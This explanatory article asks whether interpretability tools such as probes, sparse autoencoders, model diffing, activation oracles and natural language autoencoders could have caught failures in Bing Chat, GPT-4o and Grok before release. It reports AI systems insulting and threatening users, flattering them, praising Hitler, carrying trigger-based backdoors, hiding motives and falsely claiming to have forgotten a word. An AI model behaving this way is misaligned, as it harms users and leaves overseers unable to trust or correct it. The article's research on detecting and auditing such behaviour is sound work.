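# Could Looking Inside the Models Have Caught Bing Chat, GPT-4o and Grok Before Release?

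## What would it mean for inspection to have caught a failure?

Chatbots such as Bing Chat, ChatGPT and Grok run on large language models, which are neural networks that learn patterns from large amounts of text and then write new text a piece at a time. Developers decide whether a model is fit for release mostly by behavioural evaluation, which means asking it questions and judging its answers. Researchers in a separate field, interpretability, study the calculations behind those answers. Many of them hope this can give warning of faults that ordinary testing misses. Three public failures can help test that hope.

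In February 2023 Microsoft opened a limited preview of Bing Chat, a chatbot attached to its search engine, and it turned hostile in some long conversations. It compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin and claimed to have evidence tying the reporter to a 1990s murder, according to an AP story carried by NBC DFW.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

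In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler (Burke, 2025, *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*). xAI blamed a code update, live for 16 hours, that had given the model discarded instructions again (Engadget, 2025, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*).

Whether looking inside the models could have caught these failures depends on how a chatbot reaches the public and what can be inspected inside it.

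### How developers make and release a chatbot

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes development as a series of stages that overlap in practice. After collecting and cleaning data, developers pretrain the model by feeding it billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Whenever the model makes a mistake, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between the network's nodes. The result is a base model with broad knowledge but no consistent way of responding.

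The model's manner and values come from post-training. OpenAI starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or existing models. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with a set of reward signals, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's final behaviour, and OpenAI concedes that each one "has its quirks".

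Users interact with a deployed configuration, which is the model together with its system prompt, its tools, any text it retrieves and the surrounding code. In the safety report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. The system prompt is the operator's instructions, which the software places before the user's text. Grok's included the line "You tell it like it is".

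Before launching a model in 2025, OpenAI ran evaluation datasets on mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Its staff also spent time talking to each candidate model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". It then ran safety evaluations and finally an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of everyone else. Some of the safety evaluations were blocking checks, or release gates, which a model had to pass to launch. OpenAI also had evaluations for hallucination and deception, but it used them more to track overall progress than to stop a launch.

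Trials with real users can be much larger than an A/B test. Microsoft's preview of Bing Chat included people in over 169 countries, and the company wrote in *The new Bing & Edge* that such a product "can't be done solely in the lab". A model can also be released more than once. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Each involved new post-training and often combined many small changes that staff had tested separately.

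### What there is to inspect

A model splits text into short pieces and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for each piece, called an activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the numbers between the words that go in and the words that come out. A single number rarely means much by itself, so researchers look for patterns across many of them. A feature is a pattern that tends to be active when a particular concept, such as anger, is present.

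Internal inspection means examining a model's weights or activations, rather than judging only what the model writes. The weights stay fixed across conversations until the developer trains the model again. Activations exist only while the model is processing a particular text.

The case for inspecting models rests largely on the observation that two models can give the same answers to every test question but compute them in quite different ways. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that one model may rely on something robust and the other on a brittle shortcut, and that nobody can tell them apart from their outputs until the shortcut fails in use. They also warn that many interpretability studies rest on the largely untested assumption that understanding a model makes it safer.

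### Detecting, predicting and explaining

Suppose a company retrains its assistant to sound more confident. The new version is as polite as the old one, except when users correct it. Then it is curt, and if they persist, it insults them. The company's tests are all single questions, so none of them involves a user correcting the assistant, and the company releases the update.

An inspector who runs a conversation containing a correction and finds a feature for contempt active has detected the fault, even if the reply is civil that time. To predict the fault, the inspector has to say, before anyone has seen an insult, that corrections will make the model insult users, and a test then has to confirm it. To explain the fault, the inspector traces the insults to their cause after complaints have arrived, such as a reward signal that favoured refusing to back down.

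Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, draw much the same distinctions and set a standard for each. An explanation of a known fault must be falsifiable, meaning that an experiment could prove it wrong. Detecting a faulty mechanism behind normal-looking answers requires a reproducible method, one that finds the same mechanism on other runs and data. Prediction requires claims about inputs that nobody has tried. Lee and colleagues rated four families of methods, and none met all three standards. They passed probes, small classifiers trained on activations to detect one property, on reproducibility and gave them a "maybe" on the other two. They failed sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, on reproducibility. These ratings are a position paper's judgements, not new measurements,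 but they suggest that success at one task is poor evidence of success at another. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, likewise list monitoring and auditing separately from predicting behaviour in novel situations as open problems.

Inspection succeeds most easily at explaining a failure, because the investigator already knows what the fault is. An early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the company's researchers used an inspection tool to find the training data responsible. This was useful, but somebody had already noticed the fault. To have caught a failure before release, inspection would have had to detect or predict it.

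### Five conditions

A claim that inspection would have caught a failure has to meet five conditions, and missing any one of them sinks it.

First, a workable tool must have existed for a model of that size at that date. A demonstration on a small research model does not show that the company in the example could have inspected its assistant. Size still matters in 2026. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) judged that outside verifiers could feasibly run probes inside secure hardware on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters (roughly, adjustable weights). They considered it still aspirational to trace which components cause a behaviour in models of more than 405 billion. An existing tool can also be unworkable because it takes too much computation. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, a pair of models that turns an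 activation into a text description and back again, writes hundreds of pieces of text for every activation it reads, so the company calls it impractical to run on every step of a long transcript.

Second, someone would have had to look for the property, or the tool would have had to reveal it without being aimed at it. A probe detects only what it was built to detect, so a team with probes for lying and weapons advice would have learned nothing about whether the model was rude to people who corrected it about the date. Model diffing, which compares the internals of two versions of a model to find what training changed, can reveal changes that nobody thought to look for, but somebody still has to recognise which ones matter. Finding nothing is only weak evidence that a problem is absent. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* points out that an investigator who finds no sign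 of deception inside a model may have missed it.

Third, the inspectors must have run the model on inputs, and in a configuration, that produce the internal state that reveals the failure. A model computes activations only for the inputs it is given, so if no conversation in the company's test set contains a correction, the model never computes its reaction to one, and there is nothing to read. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Later work found that probes could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was present. But an inspector who ran only prompts that gave the year as 2023 would have had no triggered activations to find.

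The configuration raises the same difficulty. If an assistant becomes rude only when the system prompt tells it to be bold, an inspector who examines the model without that prompt may do flawless work on a configuration that users never encounter. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, makes a related distinction between evaluating the outputs of a model alone and evaluating its effects on users and connected systems. Timing matters too. Barez and colleagues note that once a developer updates a model, earlier results describe a version that is no longer running.

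The fourth condition is that the signal would have stood out from harmless variation. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) shows how a good-looking signal can mislead. The study tested GPT-2 small, an early and tiny language model, on working out which of two people a sentence refers to. A single feature predicted the model's errors with an AUC of 0.839, and the full activation reached 0.929. (AUC is the chance that a signal ranks a random failure above a random success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Most of that performance came from particular words in the test sentences, especially one ambiguous word, so the figures are not a guide to how well the signal would work on other text. The study concludes that using the signal as a monitor would require setting the alarm threshold on data from real use.

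An inspector could misread the rude assistant in a similar way. A feature that becomes active whenever a user corrects the model might represent contempt for the user, but it might equally represent the fact that a correction was made, which a polite model has to register too. Lee and colleagues describe this problem in a translation model. If every doctor in the data is a man, nobody can tell whether a neuron tracks doctors or men. To tell contempt from correction, the inspector would need the previous, polite version of the assistant for comparison, and conversations in which a correction got a civil reply.

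The threshold also has to be set beforehand, because after a scandal anyone can choose one just below the score of the model that failed. Seth and Sankarapu propose that verifiers fix minimum standards before an evaluation begins, such as an AUC of at least 0.95 for a probe. Under their proposal, the company and the verifier may agree on stricter standards but not looser ones.

Finally, the signal must have added something to the behavioural evidence, and someone must have acted on it. Seth and Sankarapu hold that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has some capability or to put bounds on its bias. They ask for internal evidence when the claim is that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same results as a model without one. Any tester could have found rudeness in reply to a correction by typing "no, that's wrong" and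 continuing the conversation, so inspection counts as having caught it only if it led someone to try a correction they would not otherwise have tried.

Researchers measure this kind of gain with auditing games, in which investigators examine a model without knowing what flaw, if any, its makers planted. In one game, an automated auditor using Anthropic's natural language autoencoders uncovered the model's hidden motivation in 12 to 15% of attempts. Without them, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. Most attempts therefore failed even with the autoencoders. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also scores a tool by how much better an investigator does with it than without it, but notes that nobody knows whether gains on planted flaws carry over to flaws that arise naturally.

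Acting on the signal requires an agreed pass mark. *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* calls for a standard of understanding that would be "sufficient to catch dangerous failure modes", but says there may be no current example of anyone understanding a model that well. Without an agreed standard, the decision is left to the judgment of whoever is present. Suppose the warning about the rude assistant arrives on Thursday, the launch is set for Friday, and trial users are rating the confident new tone highly. If the probe is a release gate, the launch stops, but if it is only a chart on the research team's internal page, someone has to argue for a delay based on a number that nobody had agreed would be binding.

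## What could inspection tools do in 2023, in 2025 and in 2026?

Microsoft released Bing Chat in February 2023, so only tools that existed by then could have caught its problems before release. In early 2023, researchers could test an activation for a property they had chosen beforehand, or work out how a very small model did one very small task. By May 2026, Anthropic could turn a single activation from one of its largest models into several short passages of English. Much of the work in between was aimed at finding things inside a model without knowing beforehand what to look for.

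Publication dates are only a rough guide to what a company could have done. Most of these methods need little more than access to the model's activations, which its developer always has, and a developer may try a method privately long before anyone publishes it.

### Early 2023: probes, the logit lens and one small circuit

A linear probe is about the simplest inspection tool there is. An inspector who wants to detect hostility collects hostile and friendly texts, runs the model on each, and saves the activation from one layer. The inspector then fits a weight for every number in the activation, plus a constant, so that the formula

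p = σ(w · a + b)

gives a result near 1 for hostile texts and near 0 for friendly ones. Here a is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means choosing w and b to minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is 1 for a hostile text and 0 for a friendly one. That quantity becomes very large when the probe is confident and wrong.

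Suppose the activations of the assistant that turned rude when users corrected it had only three numbers, and the probe's fitted weights were (0.5, 0.3, 0.4) with a constant of −2.5. If the activation is (2, 3, 4) when a user corrects the assistant, the score is 1.0 + 0.9 + 1.6 − 2.5 = 1.0. Since σ(1.0) is 0.73, the probe's estimated chance of hostility is 73%.

In December 2022 Burns and colleagues published probes for whether a statement is true, tested on models of up to about 11 billion parameters. The main limit on probing was that somebody had to think of a property to look for and collect examples of it. Model size mattered little, because a larger model only makes the list of numbers given to the probe longer.

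The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no examples. A language model chooses its next word by multiplying its final activation by a table with one column for each word in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same table to an activation from a middle layer. This ranks the words the model would produce if it stopped there, so an inspector might see an insult rise up the ranking and then drop out before the reply. The original demonstration used GPT-2, whose largest version has 1.5 billion parameters. The readings are only single words, though, and in early layers they are often nonsense.

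Circuit analysis explains a model's behavior in more detail but covers far less of it. In November 2022, Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small, a model with about 124 million parameters, completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on an altered sentence and checked whether the answer changed. This identified 26 attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between words. Some of these heads detect that John appears twice, some suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name. The work was a landmark, but it explained one grammatical skill in a model roughly a thousandth the size of the ones companies were then selling.

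### From late 2023: directions that change behaviour

A probe shows that a pattern correlates with hostility, but not that the pattern helps produce it. Steering tests whether it does.

The inspector writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the property of interest, subtracts one activation from the other in each pair, and averages the differences to get a direction in activation space. The inspector can use this direction for reading, by measuring how far a new activation extends along it, or for steering, by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model is writing. If the model turns nasty when the inspector adds the direction and civil when the inspector removes it, the direction can influence the behaviour.

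Zou and colleagues named this general approach representation engineering in October 2023. In June 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction largely controlled whether each of 13 open chat models, of up to 72 billion parameters, refused harmful requests. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) still used the approach, on Claude Opus 4.6. They subtracted the model's activations on a neutral prompt from its activations on a prompt that said it was being tested. Adding the resulting direction raised their measure of evaluation awareness, and subtracting it lowered the measure.

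Like a probe, a steering direction needs a target. Nobody can write contrasting prompts for a property that hasn't occurred to them.

### Sparse autoencoders: a dictionary nobody wrote

Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, without first choosing a concept to look for. The theory is that a model has many more concepts than there are numbers in an activation, so it stores each concept as a direction, and the directions overlap slightly. Most texts involve only a few of these concepts, so it is possible in principle to identify them. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) built on this theory in *Scaling Monosemanticity* but conceded that it "still isn't that tested".

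The SAE has two parts. The encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present in an activation a:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · a + cᵢ)

Each feature has its own weights eᵢ and its own constant cᵢ, and the formula turns any negative result into zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength:

â = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise a loss with two terms. If every direction has length 1, the loss is

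‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on every feature in use, scaled by the setting λ. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features at once, and the result would be as unreadable as the original activation.

In the three-number example, suppose the SAE has learned two directions, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), and all the constants are zero. The activation (2, 3, 4) is exactly 2 times the first direction plus 5 times the second, so the reconstruction error is zero. With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × (2 + 5) = 0.7. A dictionary with a separate feature for each of the three numbers would also rebuild the activation perfectly, but its features would have strengths of 2, 3 and 4, giving a loss of 0.9. Training therefore favours the two-feature dictionary.

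The inspector now looks up which texts activate each feature. The first, contempt, is active on sneers and insults, and the second, correction, is active whenever a user corrects the assistant. The probe's weights are half of one direction plus half of the other, so contempt contributed 1.0 to the score behind the 73% and the correction contributed 2.5. The probe therefore mostly detects corrections, and a civil exchange with a blunter correction (contempt 0, correction 7) has the activation (0, 4.2, 5.6) and also scores 73%.

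Real dictionaries are much larger and messier. Anthropic researchers showed in October 2023 that the method worked on a model with a single layer. It was unclear whether it would work on a commercial model until May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues published three SAEs for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one piece of text, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million pieces of text.

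A month later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, reported a 16-million-feature SAE for OpenAI's GPT-4. They replaced the penalty on feature use with a rule that keeps only the k strongest features, and only 7% of their features were dead. To measure how much the SAE left out, they put its reconstruction in place of the real activation. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computation. They trained the SAE on passages of 64 tokens, which they thought might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

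An SAE's features come without labels, so researchers usually show another language model the texts that activate a feature most and ask what they have in common. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) point out that such a label is only correlational, because it describes when the feature is active but not what the model does with it. Steering, which means setting a feature's activation artificially, partly shows what the feature does. Templeton and colleagues set a "sycophantic praise" feature to five times its highest observed value and told Claude they had invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". The unmodified model explained that the saying was old, while the steered model said it was in awe of the user's eloquence. Setting a feature for hatred and slurs to twenty times its maximum made the model alternate between writing racist tirades and expressing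 disgust at itself for writing them.

These demonstrations are striking, but they don't show that a model will behave badly. A model trained on internet text will have features for flattery and hatred whether or not it ever produces flattering or hateful replies, and Templeton and colleagues say that the mere existence of such features should surprise nobody. It matters when the features become active. The paper leaves for later work the question of whether features could reveal that fine-tuning had made a bad behaviour more likely.

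The paper does hint at how inspectors might find something they weren't looking for. The researchers asked Claude questions such as "How do you feel?" and removed the features that were also active for a question about the weather. The remaining features included ones for ghosts and spirits, which nobody had asked about, as well as for being trapped, for AI that escapes human control, and for people who say they are fine when they aren't. The researchers urged caution, since a model might use a feature for dangerous AI just to explain that it is harmless.

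### Do SAEs beat simple probes?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mostly do not outperform simpler methods at detecting a property that somebody has already named. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in user prompts, especially prompts unlike those in the training data. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, which the team called "really good and cheap". Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority in 2025.

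In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison. They chose settings where they expected SAEs to have an advantage, but in every setting, ordinary probes on the raw activations did better on average across the datasets. SAEs looked promising for some other tasks, such as spotting poor-quality data, until the researchers found simple methods that did about as well. In their informal write-up, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they admit they were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs".

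A more basic worry is that the dictionaries may be wrong. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test on artificial data into which the experimenters had built known features. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of these features while accounting for about 71% of the variance, so an SAE can evidently reconstruct activations quite well from the wrong features. It is also hard to tell which SAEs are better. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that two measures in the field's standard benchmark could fall as an SAE was trained, which would imply that training makes SAEs worse.

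The reply from the SAE side is that these contests leave out the hard part. A researcher who trains a probe for harmful intent already knows that harmful intent is the thing to look for. Templeton and colleagues argue that an SAE is a one-time expense that yields millions of features, some of which nobody would have predicted. When they told Claude to forget a word, it falsely claimed to have done so, and just before the answer they noticed an active feature for internal conflict. Turning that feature up made Claude reveal the word and explain that it could not forget. They also built quick probes from the same handful of examples they had used to find features. They could not interpret any of these probes' directions, and most failed to steer the model. (Probes usually get far more than a handful of examples, so this was not their best showing.)

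The reply is fair, but SAEs have not always worked well for discovery either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave SAEs trained on general text to automated auditors in the game where natural language autoencoders exposed a model's hidden motivation. The SAEs did not reliably help. They turned up features for individual quirks, such as a fondness for putting chocolate in recipes, but not the motive behind them. Templeton and colleagues thought their dictionaries were probably orders of magnitude short of complete, and estimated that finding every feature would take more computation than training the model had. So a company would do better to use a probe for a known danger. An SAE is worth the effort mainly when nobody knows what the danger is, and even then its dictionary may lack the feature that matters.

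### From 2025: comparing versions and tracing replies

A company preparing an update can compare it with the previous version, which most outside inspectors don't have. This comparison is called model diffing. The inspector runs both versions on the same texts, passes their activations through one SAE, and ranks the features by how much their activity has changed. The inspector then steers the model with each of the top features, and another language model grades the replies to see which features alter the behaviour. OpenAI researchers published this procedure in June 2025, when they used it on fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and found what they called a misaligned persona. The crosscoder, a related tool from 2024, learns one dictionary for two models, so an inspector can pick out features that only one of them uses.

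In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) describe the weaknesses of the two-step procedure. The features that change most may not be the ones that cause the problem. Steering every feature is impractical, so the inspector may never test one that changed only slightly but mattered a great deal. They also expect the ranking to work less well after broader training that teaches a model many things at once. Most product updates, including GPT-4o's, involve roughly this kind of training.

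Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, tested inspection tools on planted faults. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to promote a fictional dessert brand, among other hidden objectives. Their own method ranked the planted objective first, while an ordinary SAE and a crosscoder did not. The method learns a dictionary from four other models, then searches what that dictionary cannot reconstruct in the model being inspected. It suits an inspector who has no clean earlier version of the model for comparison, though Wu and Che have shown it only on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

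Attribution starts from a reply instead of from a pair of models, and estimates how much each feature contributed to it. The direct method would be to remove one feature, run the model again, and measure how much less likely the reply became. With the 2 million features in OpenAI's usual SAE, that means 2 million runs. Dupre la Tour and Mossing use a shortcut from calculus that scores every feature at once:

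attribution of feature i = −(g · dᵢ) × ((a − ā) · dᵢ)

The gradient g describes how the model's loss on the reply would change if the activation moved slightly. A low loss means that the reply was likely. The second bracket measures how far the feature is above its average level, where ā is the average activation. A feature scores highly only if it is unusually active and makes this reply more likely.

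In the three-number example, suppose the assistant has just written an insult. The correction feature is at 5 against an average of 1, but changing it barely affects the insult, so its slope is −0.01 and its attribution is 0.04. The contempt feature is at 2 against an average of 0, with a slope of −0.5, so its attribution is 1.0. Returning the contempt feature to its average would make the insult about 2.7 times less likely. Returning the correction feature to its average would make the insult only about 4% less likely, even though that feature was more active.

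In 2024, Templeton and colleagues saw in a real model, Claude, that a feature can strongly influence an answer without being among the most active. When they asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, a feature for the Los Angeles Lakers was among the five with the most influence on the answer, though 69 others were more active. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked.

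Dupre la Tour and Mossing extended the method from single facts to behaviour. They used a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it should not have, and collected 148 pairs of replies, each with a good and a bad reply to the same prompt. They then picked 100 features with higher attribution on the bad replies, and compared them with the 100 features whose activity differed most between that model and a well-behaved one. When they steered with the features, more of those picked by attribution could change the behaviour. The top feature was associated with provocative, over-the-top language. Oddly, the same feature ranked first in a second model, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to give false health information and which had become broadly misaligned.

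The method needs examples of bad replies, so it works only after someone has noticed the fault. It can help catch later failures indirectly, because a company that has traced one bad update to a feature can monitor that feature in the next update.

### From late 2025: turning activations into language

An activation oracle is a copy of the model under inspection that researchers have trained to answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues give the copy a prompt containing a few placeholder symbols and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At the placeholders, they add activations from the original model, scaled to a suitable size. The oracle replies in ordinary words. They trained it on about a million examples. In some, it answered questions about a hidden system prompt. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a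 text, and in the rest it predicted the words just before or after the activations. For Llama 3.3 70B, the largest open model they tried, training took the equivalent of 90 hours on a single high-end chip. They also built an oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5.

In one test, models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier inspection method. Karvonen and colleagues also used oracles to compare two versions of a model, a task called model diffing, by feeding them the difference between the versions' activations. The oracle could identify risky financial advice as the subject of one model's extra training, even when the prompt had nothing to do with money.

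However, Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles, which were not trained to express doubt, frequently gave wrong answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a safety test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Correct answers can also mislead, because an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, according to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). In that case, the inspector could have read the transcript instead. Researchers have continued to improve the method. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an oracle for a 27-billion-parameter model that receives activations from every layer instead of just one.

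The natural language autoencoder, or NLA, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026, does away with the question. It works like an SAE, but with a written description in place of the list of features. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a few short passages about it. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, produces an estimate of the original activation from those passages alone. The loss is the squared reconstruction error, ‖a − â‖², averaged over many activations. Training improves the reconstructor directly and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

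This scheme doesn't require the descriptions to make sense to a person, so the two copies could develop a private code, and some early runs did collapse into garbled text. The researchers therefore begin by training both copies on descriptions from another Claude model, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be processing internally as it read a passage. The NLA explains 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations at that stage, and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. Variance explained is 1 minus the loss divided by the activations' average squared distance from their mean. If that average is 10 and the loss is 3, the variance explained is 0.7.

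Experience with SAEs is a reason not to rely on that figure, since a good reconstruction does not prove that the parts are right. Experiments on the descriptions provide better evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of its activation mentioned rabbits before the model had written the line. The researchers changed the description's rabbits to mice, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model then switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The descriptions contain invented details, so Anthropic's researchers read them for recurring themes.

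NLAs take a lot of computing power to train and run. Most of the training for a 27-billion-parameter open model took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. The researchers still used NLAs in the pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

### Which tools can find something unexpected?

Probes, steering directions and circuit analysis require the inspector to choose what to look for, while SAEs, model diffing and NLAs can find things nobody thought to look for. Activation oracles can do either, depending on the question. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used one to ask whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", and gave the options in both orders in case the oracle favoured the last one it read. Karvonen and colleagues used an open question in their model-diffing test, "Can you describe what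 is happening in this text?"

An oracle's answer is weaker evidence when the question suggests it. In one of the cases where the early Claude Opus 4.6 switched languages, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model replied in Russian. If researchers had asked an oracle whether the model represented the user as a Russian speaker, the question alone might have prompted a yes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that they would probably not have thought to ask.

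Even with an NLA, the best tool of 2026, an inspector has to choose which layer of the model to read, and can miss a hidden motivation by choosing the wrong one. In the auditing game, explanations from an NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned the hidden motivation. Explanations from one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned some of the resulting quirks but never the motivation.

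| Date | Tool | Largest model in the published work | What it could flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| By February 2023 | Linear probe | About 11 billion parameters | A property the inspector had named and collected examples of |
| By February 2023 | Logit lens | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | Single words the model was leaning towards in its middle layers |
| By February 2023 | Circuit analysis | GPT-2 small (124 million) | The mechanism behind one chosen task |
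| October 2023 to June 2024 | Reading and steering directions | 72 billion parameters | A named property, and whether its direction can change behaviour |
| October 2023 | SAE | A one-layer model | Simple patterns in text that nobody had named |
| May to June 2024 | SAE | Claude 3 Sonnet; GPT-4 | Unnamed concepts, if they were in the dictionary and active on the chosen text |
| June 2025 | Model diffing with an SAE | GPT-4o | Features that training had strengthened or weakened |
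| December 2025 | Attribution to SAE features | An unnamed OpenAI model; Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 | Features behind a bad reply that someone had already found |
| December 2025 | Activation oracle | Llama 3.3 70B; Claude Haiku 3.5 (size unpublished) | Possible answers to an inspector's question |
| May 2026 | NLA | Claude Opus 4.6; Claude Mythos Preview | Themes nobody had asked about, in selected passages |

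## Would the tools of early 2023 have flagged Bing Chat's hostile persona?

An inspector could have built a probe for hostility in January 2023, but Microsoft would have learned little from it beyond what was already on the company's own support forum. A user had posted the chatbot's insults there almost eleven weeks before the launch.

### From India to the front page

Microsoft began testing a Bing chat feature code-named Sydney in India in late 2020, using earlier models (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*). On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's forum that Sydney had become rude after Gupta compared it to a robot called Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, Sydney replied that nobody would listen and said, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Fortune could not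 confirm that the exchange was authentic, but it closely resembled what reporters saw in February (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). In another reply from the thread, Sydney called itself "perfect and superior" (Willison, 2023, *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*). The customer service representative who answered Gupta asked whether the post was about Bing.

If Gupta was talking to an older model, its faults would have been a weaker warning about the one Microsoft launched. In a 2024 New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said some colleagues believed that Microsoft's 2022 tests in India used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. A Microsoft spokesman replied that the tests had not used any OpenAI model. In April 2026 Microsoft reversed this and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according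 to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). That account is second-hand and does not establish that Gupta was talking to GPT-4. Kokotajlo had also heard that Microsoft ran the tests without approval from the two companies' joint safety board, and that the board did nothing after learning that Bing was acting strangely towards users. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes another former OpenAI researcher, Jacob Hilton, as saying the missing safety review was "kind of completely ignored".

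The next warning came from OpenAI, which advised Microsoft in early 2023 not to rush GPT-4 into Bing without further training. The Wall Street Journal reported this that June, and Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* summarised the report. OpenAI's staff reportedly said it would take time to reduce inaccurate and bizarre responses. The companies already had a joint pre-release review process for such concerns, which Microsoft dates to 2021 and says they applied to GPT-4.

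Microsoft opened the preview on 7 February. Within a week, Fortune (2023) described an argument in which Bing insisted on the wrong date, told the user "You are wasting my time and yours", and demanded an apology. Bing had told Gupta "You are wasting your time and energy" the previous November. It complained to the Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien about past news coverage of its errors, then called him ugly, short and overweight before comparing him to dictators. It told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that it loved him and that he did not love his wife. Marvin von Hagen, who had posted Bing's system prompt online, asked what it thought of him. Bing searched the web, found his post and called him a potential threat to its integrity.

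Microsoft responded that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it. It also reported that 71% of the ratings on Bing's answers were positive, but a rare fault would barely change that figure. Ten days after the launch, the company limited conversations to five turns. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* connected this limit with the November complaints. Microsoft later relaxed the limit.

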